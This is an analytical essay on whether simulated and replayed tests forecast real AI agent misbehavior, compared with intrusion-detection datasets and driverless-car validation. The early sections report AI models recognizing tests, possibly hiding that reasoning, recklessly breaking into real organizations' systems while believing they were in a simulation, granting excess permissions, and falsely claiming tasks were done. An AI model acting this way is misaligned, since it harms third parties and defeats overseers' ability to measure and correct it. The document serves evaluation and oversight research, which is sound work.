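Being able to recognize a test is also different from mentioning it. The detector identified nearly every sample from 15 tests of deceptive or disloyal behavior, but in eight of those tests GPT-5.2's own reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. The 26.8% in the table is the combined rate of such mentions for all 15 tests. Nearly all of it comes from one test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7%. Weighting each test equally would reduce the combined rate to about 4.5%.

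A model may also recognize a test without writing that down. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on "metagaming", its name for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. In one test of its o3 model, the share of samples containing such reasoning fell from 54.9% late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released version. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

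### Believing that nothing is real

Anthropic's experience with cybersecurity exercises suggests that recognizing a test doesn't always make models behave better, so a developer can't assume that the misbehavior rate in a test is a minimum for real use. The instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In four incidents, models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July.

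Anthropic first said that the models apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models had written. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited one record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

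Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Anthropic concludes that a model appears more likely to take harmful actions when it believes it is in a simulation.

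This is suggestive but not conclusive. A model might decide to act first and then use the simulation as an excuse. In the recreated exercises, the model's belief that it was in a simulation was also correct, and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Still, a simulated test can evidently exaggerate misbehavior as well as hide it. An oversight scheme will have to escalate or block more actions in a simulated workload than in real use if agents are more reckless there, and fewer if they are more careful. A developer who knows only that the agent recognized the test can't tell whether to adjust the measured escalation and block rates up or down.

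Replaying moments from the incidents also showed that a single log may not show a model's typical behaviour. One model stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the same model from that point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic warns against using its single-turn reruns to judge how newer models would behave, because each rerun began with actions another model had already taken. A newer model might never get into that position. The ChatGPT forecasts have a similar limitation, because Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation. Longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts in their early experiments, but this may not hold for agents, which have many more opportunities than chatbots to change their situation.

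### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model use the real services could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI employees had done with Codex, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four sources of information:

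- the original record, so that an identical command could return an identical result
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run many commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared two endings to the same opening, one real and one replayed, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the replay 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing.

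A different judge might still notice differences that this one missed, since the judge and the simulating model were both versions of GPT-5.4 and may have shared blind spots. More importantly, a simulation can fool an excellent judge and still forecast rare misbehavior badly. Suppose one real task in 1,000 includes an unusual tool failure that makes the agent do something dangerous, and the simulation never reproduces that failure. A judge that spotted every such omission and guessed on all the other tasks would be right 50.05% of the time, so the replays would seem almost perfect, but the forecast would miss all the danger from those failures. This is a realistic worry because Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior.

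Comparing behavior directly is more informative. OpenAI reports that when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behavior were similar to those in the real records, "just about, within error bars". Those error bars leave room for sizable differences in the rarest behaviors. The team could also include only tasks for which it had the full state of the code, and those tasks may differ from the rest.

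OpenAI has continued to use replays before releases. It replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger test for agents, in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed 54,218 replayed coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. One example was giving an automated helper broader permissions than its work required.

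The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance. Both models did the same tasks with simulated tools, so many flaws in the simulation would affect them equally. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone. Astra's rate, about one task in 1,600, is still a useful rough estimate of how often an oversight scheme at OpenAI might encounter serious overreach. Like any alert rate, it depends on the monitor's accuracy.

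These replays were easier to recognize than the earlier ones. They fooled the judge 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative because several different models produced the original records. But Astra is the model whose behavior might change if it suspects a test. Measuring how often Astra mentions being tested during real coding work would show whether the 9.6% is due to the replays or is normal for Astra.

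When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated test recognition doesn't explain the improvement. Unstated recognition could still contribute, especially since OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol can. In separate tests of Astra, Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

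### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

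Forecasts for ordinary chat are surprisingly accurate, considering that the replayed conversations were two to three years old. An outside auditor could use them to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a 50% increase in a problem's frequency.

A companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors for misaligned actions, as opposed to disallowed content. The average error was 3.6 times when the grader could read the model's reasoning, compared with 2.5 in the paper, and 4.0 times when it could not, compared with 3.1. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the companion analysis including o3 and GPT-5 as well as the paper's three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The lists of behaviors also differ slightly. If all five models count equally and the lists made no difference, the average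 error for the two added models must have been about 5.3 times when the grader could read the reasoning. An auditor therefore can't assume that the error found for one model will hold for another.

In both analyses, the forecasts were somewhat worse without the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. The effect was larger for some behaviors. The error for concealed uncertainty, for example, roughly tripled, probably because the grader could no longer compare doubts in the reasoning with the model's confident answer.

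Forecasts from WildChat are much less accurate for the behaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviors as for the others. That ratio can't come from the same averages as the overall error of 3.6. The six are among eight kinds of misaligned action, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1, so the six can average at most about 4.5. The 37 may come from unadjusted rates, where a forecast close to zero can produce a huge ratio. Forecasts for these six behaviors were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the weakness is real even if its size is uncertain.

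This may be because many of the conversations were short. About two-thirds of the sample contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Short chats rarely give a model a chance to misuse a tool or misreport a long piece of work. Public records of coding sessions, such as SWE-chat, contain many more of those opportunities. Before auditors could rely on forecasts from these sessions, a company with private records would have to compare the forecasts with its agents' real behavior, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

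## Synthetic attack traffic in network intrusion detection

A generation before anyone tested permission checkers for AI agents, network security researchers had to work out what tests with simulated attacks could show. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or computer logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Like a permission checker, it has to pick out a few dangerous events among many harmless ones. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested such systems for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, on traffic that the laboratory had generated.

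### The DARPA evaluations

The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. It would have preferred real traffic, but *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) describes problems with two ways of getting it. Recording a working network while attacking it would have exposed private information and could have damaged the network. Removing private information from recordings before adding attacks would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session, and the added attacks could have left telltale traces.

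Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, edited documents and browsed the web. Modified software made a few real machines look like thousands. To avoid copying anyone's email, the programs generated some messages using the word and word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real ones. The share of traffic from each service, and its variation over the day, resembled what the laboratory had observed at Air Force bases.

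The laboratory then launched more than 300 automated attacks from outside the simulated base. Some were probes, which search a network for weak points, and some were denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a machine or service. Others let an outsider into a machine or gave an ordinary user full control of it. Six research groups tuned their detection systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, then tried to find the attacks in two unlabeled weeks. For each system, the laboratory plotted the share of attacks found against the number of false alarms per day.

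*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second evaluation, in which eight groups entered 18 systems. This time the training data included two weeks without attacks, meant for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. An alarm counted as a detection if it named the right machine and came during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. Almost all the systems reached their best detection rate at ten false alarms a day or fewer.

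### McHugh's critique

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), argued that such false-alarm figures deserved little weight. Background traffic causes false alarms, so the figures are informative only if synthetic traffic triggers false alarms about as often as real traffic does. McHugh found no published evidence that anyone had checked this. A detector may react to features of the traffic that nobody measured, so realistic word frequencies in email don't show that the rates match. Real networks also carry malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, many of which look like attacks. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not considered including them.

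The volume of traffic was also a problem. On four training days that McHugh examined, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. McHugh estimated that the same systems might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day at more realistic rates. Lippmann and colleagues said the volume was representative of what they had measured at the start of the project, though low for a large commercial or academic site. If so, the false-alarm counts might apply to a quiet base but not to a busy one. Lippmann and colleagues also warned readers not to misinterpret the low counts, which they thought might be due to the light, steady traffic. They planned to check the counts on live traffic.

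McHugh also criticized the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, 99 denial-of-service attacks, 34 attacks that let an outsider in and 114 that gave a user full control. On real networks, probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks. The mix can greatly affect a system's overall detection rate. Suppose a system matched the best 1998 result in each category, finding about 97% of probes, 65% of denial-of-service attacks, 35% of outsider attacks and 70% of attempts to gain full control. It would find about 66% of the 120 attacks in the test weeks, 17 of which were probes. If nine in ten attacks were probes and the others kept their proportions, it would find about 93%.

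Most of the 1998 attacks also targeted the same few machines. A participant who noticed this during training could have configured a system to watch only those machines, which would have cut its false alarms without making it better at recognizing attacks. McHugh doesn't accuse anyone of doing this. Defenders of a real network don't know in advance which machines an attacker will choose.

DARPA wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but, according to McHugh, had not specified the unit. The rate would differ depending on whether it was calculated over packets, connections or whole sessions. Counting false alarms per day avoids choosing a unit, but the result then depends on how fast the traffic arrives. McHugh points out that changing only the timestamps in the data could produce any daily rate.

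### Attacks that came from the wrong machine

McHugh had shown that the laboratory lacked evidence that its synthetic traffic was realistic. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found evidence that the traffic was unrealistic by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work".

The detector looks at one byte of each packet that opens a connection to the base. During training, it records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur. Afterwards, it raises an alarm when a new value appears, unless another new value appeared in the past minute. Using only the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks. The four best systems in the official evaluation found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with a limit of 100 false alarms.

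Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server, in both training and testing:

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
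| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

A packet's "time to live" field can reveal that it belongs to a simulated attack. The sender sets this number, and each router that forwards the packet lowers it by one, discarding the packet if the number reaches zero. In the simulation, many attack packets had a value one lower than packets in the background traffic. Seven unrelated kinds of attack had values of 253 or 126, which never occurred in the training traffic.

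Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines, even when both carried the same sender address. In 1999, the laboratory ran most attacks from a dedicated machine because that made them easier to record and label. But a detector could then find an attack from a trace of the test setup unrelated to what the attack did. Real traffic hides this trace because it varies far more. Mahoney and Chan counted 177 different time-to-live values in the university traffic and only nine in the simulation.

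The senders' addresses had a similar flaw. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the simulated training traffic, and half of them appeared within the first 0.1% of that traffic. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the recording. A new address was therefore suspicious in the simulated traffic, but a public web server gets new visitors all the time.

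More sophisticated detectors relied on the same clues. LERAD, which Mahoney and Chan had designed earlier, learns rules about connections. With 100 false alarms allowed, it found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in one of the mixed sets. Mahoney and Chan also judged whether each detection made sense, given what the attack did. Plausible detections fell from 49 to 25 and implausible ones from 38 to 5.

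Adding real traffic removed most of the detections that looked like artifacts, but it also removed about half of the plausible ones. Some of those may have reflected a real ability to detect attacks that failed in a more varied environment, while others may have depended on artifacts that the researchers did not recognize. The results from the mixed traffic aren't field detection rates either, because the real traffic came from one server behind a firewall, was collected about three years after the simulation, and contained some attacks.

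A workload for AI agents can have the same defect if its dangerous and harmless actions come from different sources. For example, if a language model writes all the attacks and the harmless actions come from recorded work, a checker may learn to recognize the model's style or its invented file names. Abbasi and colleagues' retest of a detector with tool names hidden shows how much surface features can matter. A simple test is to give a crude classifier only features that shouldn't matter, such as message length or the format of file names. If it can separate the dangerous actions from the harmless ones, the workload's miss and false-block rates are suspect.

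### The case for a shared dataset

Despite its flaws, the DARPA data let different groups test their systems on the same labeled attacks. Earlier published tests had used a handful of attack types and little background traffic, and many other evaluations were confidential. By the second evaluation, more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 data, and 24 participants had entered a machine-learning contest based on it. McHugh conceded that no other substantial body of data allowed repeatable comparisons. Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated attacks and proposed adding real background traffic, because a new dataset would have been very expensive.

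This is a good defense of publishing the data but a weaker defense of the rankings, because a detector that examined one byte of the sender's address would have been competitive with the best systems. A shared test compares two detectors fairly only if its artifacts help both equally. Anomaly detectors could have benefited most from the artifacts because they look for anything unusual, including unusual features of the simulation.

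Some comparisons between detectors do hold up, though only tests on the mixed traffic could show this. SPADE, another anomaly detector, found eight attacks in the simulated traffic in its default mode and between seven and nine in the three mixed sets, even with 200 false alarms allowed. LERAD found 29 or 30 in the mixed sets with half as many false alarms. It found about eleven times as many attacks as SPADE in the simulated traffic and about four times as many in the mixed sets.

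Researchers kept using the data long after these problems were public. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, describe it as widely used despite its known artifacts, and report another artifact, extreme variation in the traffic over time. The data was also less accessible than the case for sharing suggests, since US export restrictions prevented Axelsson, who was working in Sweden, from examining the 1998 data.

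### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson's base-rate calculation shows what the false-alarm figures would mean at a small, imagined site. It has a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. Axelsson groups the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

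If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, it would raise about two correct alarms and one false alarm a day, so 66% of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that figure would fall to 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, the 0.1% rate that DARPA had set as its goal, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be right even if it caught every intrusion.

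The least certain part of this argument is how many false alarms people can tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

The DARPA tests made alarms look more trustworthy than they would be at Axelsson's site. The 1998 test averaged 12 attacks a day (120 in ten days). If a detector found 70% of attacks, raised one alarm for each and produced ten false alarms a day, 46% of its alarms would be correct in the test. At Axelsson's site, with two attacks a day and the same number of false alarms, 12% would be correct.

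Axelsson also noticed that when the laboratory introduced new attacks, detection fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that the background traffic, unlike the attacks, had not changed between training and testing. If so, a system with too narrow a model of normal traffic would not have raised more false alarms in the test. Mahoney and Chan's later finding that the simulated traffic was too predictable supports this suspicion.

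### Learned detectors and later datasets

Companies rarely deployed detectors that learn normal traffic, despite years of promising research results. Sommer and Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), attribute this to the nature of the task. Machine learning is usually better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new and deciding that it is malicious. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common. When an alarm shows only that something is unusual, a person still has to work out whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Errors are also far more serious here than in, say, product recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm. They also cite the lack of good test data and the presence of adversaries.

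The semantic gap in intrusion detection has a close parallel in agent oversight. A checker may correctly detect that an agent is contacting a server for the first time, but the reviewer needs to know whether the user wanted the agent to contact it.

Newer public datasets replaced the outdated traffic but did not fix the underlying problems. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, became one of the most popular. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found errors in how its creators had generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections, calculated features and assigned labels. Their corrections rebuilt or relabeled more than 20% of the records. When labels are wrong, a detector can be penalized for a correct classification or score higher by learning to reproduce the labeling errors.

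*On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) tested whether classifiers trained on one dataset work on another. The datasets were CICIDS2017, a successor from 2018 and corrected versions of both. The classifiers were almost perfect when trained and tested on the same dataset, but mostly did no better than chance when tested on a different one. Artifacts in the data or real differences between the networks and attacks could explain the drop. Either way, a near-perfect score on one dataset is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another network.

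McHugh had passed on a similar warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in software that spots words in recorded speech. Moshier had found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because using a different test set changed the outcome. Results became stable only with a much larger test set.

### Attackers choose their attacks

Even with better background traffic and correct labels, the demographers' reweighting in the first section can't account for attackers who respond to the defense. Reweighting assumes that the defense doesn't affect each kind of event's share of real use, but these attackers can change those shares.

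In the 1999 results, the best system in each category found 72% of old attacks on average, but only 19% of new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten of the 58 attack types. The comparison covered 113 old attacks and 45 new ones, so the combined rate would be about 57% if those averages applied to every attack. That rate depends on how many new attacks the laboratory decided to write, and it would fall to 19% if attackers used only new ones.

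Deploying a detector can cause such a shift. Axelsson expected that the makers of commercial systems would fail to keep their detection rules secret and that capable intruders would adapt to them. A product may therefore detect a smaller share of attacks a year after its release than it did in tests beforehand, even if the product and the network haven't changed.

The limits of an attack test can be stated exactly. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a given defense, T the set of attacks in the test and A the larger set of attacks that someone could use. Then

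average of s over T ≤ highest s in T ≤ highest s in A

An attacker who knows the defense well and can carry out any attack in A will succeed with the probability on the right. The test measures only the first two quantities, so it gives a minimum for such an attacker's probability of success. Less capable attackers may do much worse than the test average, for example if they only run old tools that every detector recognizes. The average is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

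Repeating the same attacks more times doesn't establish the highest rate at which an attacker could succeed. For example, the 720 failed attempts to mislead Claude Code's agents put an upper limit on the success rate of the attacks in that test, but not on that of attacks someone might write after studying the product.

An attack test is much better at showing that a weakness exists, since one success is enough. McHugh reports a reviewer's comment that the DARPA systems' failure to detect new attacks was unquestionable and almost independent of the background traffic, the test network and the scoring. McHugh agreed, and added that the laboratory could probably have shown it with much less effort.

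Unlike an attacker, an AI agent that deletes the wrong files by accident isn't choosing an action that a checker is likely to miss. Developers can therefore use a sample of ordinary work to estimate how often such accidents happen and how often the checker stops them. They can't do this if they combine accidents and deliberate attacks in one miss rate, because the combined rate isn't stable even if the rate for accidents is.

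## Simulation and road evidence for driverless cars

Deaths are so rare per mile that test driving alone can't show whether a driverless car is safe, so researchers also use simulation. They have tied simulated tests to real driving more carefully than anyone has yet done for AI agents, by measuring how often each dangerous situation occurs on the road. They can measure this because other drivers, unlike the attackers who adapt to an intrusion detector, rarely study a driverless car to find out how to make it crash.

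### The miles a road test would need

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, and C is the required level of confidence, then the number of miles without a death must be

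n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The zero-failure limit from the first section applies here, with miles as the trials. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 3.0/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

A safe car could easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than the human rate, a car must drive about 11 billion miles. If the rate is only 5% lower, it must drive 215 billion.

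Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car matches their rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods alongside test driving, including simulation and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. Their calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, so a major software update weakens the case for counting miles driven before it.

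### Disengagements and escalations

From 2014, California required companies to report how often their test cars "disengaged", meaning that control returned to a human. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered both failures of the technology and cases in which the driver had to take over for safety. The count therefore combined times when the system stopped by itself with times when a person stepped in. Tests of AI agents usually separate the two, as escalations and user interruptions.

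Miles per disengagement could change enormously within a year:

| Company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 205 (2018) | 18,050 (2019) |
| Apple | 1.1 (2018) | 118 (2019) |
| Waymo | 11,000 (2018) | 13,219 (2019) |
| Nuro | 2,044 (2024) | 646 (2025) |

Baidu's improvement put it ahead of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. But TechNode (2020) reported that Baidu's 2019 figure came from six disengagements in 108,300 miles. If the disengagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000. That range includes the figures for Waymo, Cruise (12,221 miles per disengagement) and AutoX (10,685), the three companies The Robot Report listed just below Baidu. Apple's figure improved about a hundredfold while, according to VentureBeat, its test mileage fell by more than 90%.

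Ranking companies by miles per disengagement would have been unfair even with more data. In the 2025 reports, Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo 19,234, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. With 20 disengagements for Zoox and 174 for Waymo, chance can't explain the threefold gap, but different roads or instructions to drivers could. Each company decided for itself when a driver should disengage, and the rate depended largely on where the car was driving, according to South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?* The reports also left out driving under commercial deployment permits, so they didn't cover Waymo's regular robotaxi service.

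The mix of roads alone can greatly change how often a car disengages. Suppose a car disengages once every 2,000 miles in cities and once every 20,000 miles on highways. It will average about 3,600 miles per disengagement if half its miles are on highways, and about 10,500 if 90% are. A company could also improve its average by telling safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which might make testing more dangerous. AI developers who compete on low escalation rates have a similar incentive to let agents proceed when they should ask.

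California has now abandoned disengagement reports, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV announced the adoption of new rules on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions taking effect later. The rules require companies to report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled.

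A takeover now counts as a system failure only if a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. Deciding this still requires judgment, but hard braking has a more objective definition. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) defines it as losing at least 3 meters per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Instruments can record hard braking regardless of the company's policy on takeovers, although its frequency still depends on the roads. A comparable count for AI agents might include every deletion of live data without a backup, whether or not a person approved it.

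The new rules also require test miles, but far fewer than Kalra and Paddock's calculation would. According to Inside Global Tech, an ordinary car needs at least 100,000 miles of testing before driverless commercial use. Even if it had no crashes in that distance, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the reported human rate of 190. This much testing can expose a very bad system, but it can't show that a good one is as safe as a human driver. California therefore also requires a "safety case", a document with evidence on at least 14 areas of safety.

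### Reweighted testing

Instead of waiting for dangerous situations to occur, testers can create more of them and correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It has four steps:

1. Measure how often each scenario occurs in real traffic, P(x).
2. Choose how often to test it, q(x), giving dangerous scenarios a larger share.
3. Run the tests and record each crash.
4. Multiply each crash by P(x)/q(x), add up the results and divide by the number of tests.

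As a formula,

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where crashᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on 1% of real trips and that the other 99% are ordinary. A tester runs 20,000 simulated trips, half of each kind. The car crashes in 200 of the 10,000 trips with a cut-in and in one of the 10,000 ordinary trips:

| Scenario | Real share | Test share | Weight | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
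|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-in | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 200 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The raw crash rate is about 1%, but the weighted rate is 5.98/20,000, or 0.03%. The single ordinary crash contributes a third of that estimate. With no ordinary crashes, the estimate would have been 0.02%, and with two, 0.04%. Testing dangerous scenarios more often therefore saves effort only if most real crashes happen in them. Otherwise the estimate depends on a few crashes with large weights.

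The method resembles the reweighting in the first section, but each simulated trip can have its own weight, calculated from the probability of every move the surrounding vehicles make. The tester therefore doesn't need to sort every situation into a few broad categories, which is useful in traffic because vehicles' moves can combine in an enormous number of ways.

The estimate applies to real roads only if three conditions hold. First, the frequencies used in the weights must match those on real roads. If cut-ins occur on 2% of trips instead of 1%, the estimate rises from 0.03% to 0.05%. Second, every scenario that could cause a crash must have some chance of appearing in the test. If pedestrians step out from behind parked vans on one trip in 10,000 and the car hits half of them, the true crash rate is 0.035%, but a simulation without pedestrians will still give 0.03% however many trips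 it runs. Third, the car and everyone around it must behave in the simulation as they would on the road. If the car crashes in 4% of real cut-ins but only 2% of simulated ones, the estimate will be too low even with correct weights.

### A test with hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known application of this idea. Simulated vehicles surround the car being tested. Most of the time they drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move. A neural network learns which vehicle should do this, when, and with what probability.

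Training such a network is hard because almost nothing in traffic leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In one experiment, they discarded 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress on the same task.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the car's crash rate to within 30% took about 190 million short drives in ordinary traffic. In the hostile traffic it took an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in hostile traffic, but weighting the results gave approximately the same crash rate as in ordinary traffic. The method also gave similar results to ordinary traffic for crash type, impact speed and near misses. For simulated trips of 25 kilometers, about the length of an American commute, the method was 940 times faster.

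Feng and colleagues checked these estimates against their own simulation of ordinary traffic, built from recorded driving. This is a good test of whether the weighting works, but it is less precise than one might expect from 234 million ordinary drives. At the reported crash rate, those drives produced only about 37 crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark runs from about 30% below the estimate to 38% above it. The comparison also can't show whether the simulated traffic causes crashes as often as real traffic does, because both the estimates and the benchmark came from the simulator.

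The researchers then tested a real Lincoln car on two tracks, feeding virtual vehicles into its software as it drove. The crash estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, and the largest claimed speed-up, around 100,000 times, comes from this comparison. Nobody can run that many track tests to check the estimates directly. The experiment shows that the method can work with a physical car, but it doesn't establish that the estimated crash rate would hold on public roads.

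The simulation covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues say the method could extend to weather and other conditions if researchers collected enough data on them. Until then, the results can't include crashes caused by heavy rain, for example.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and how its results correlate with physical tests. UN guidelines on automated driving also cover the soundness of the simulator's data and algorithms and the training of its users. Showing that a judge cannot tell a replay from the original, as in OpenAI's coding tests, would not meet the requirement to correlate simulated results with physical tests.

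### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's data through March 2026 covers about 220 million miles driven without a human driver in five areas, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The company calculates that its cars had 94% (47) fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. That implies about three crashes, compared with an expected 50. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 82% to 99%.

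A September update extended Waymo's record to 271 million miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Compared with a human benchmark, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*) and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer than expected (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). These numbers imply about 185 injury crashes against an expected 1,026, so chance could move the 82% by only about three percentage points. The human benchmark is a more likely source of error, but it would have to be about 5.5 times too high to erase the whole advantage.

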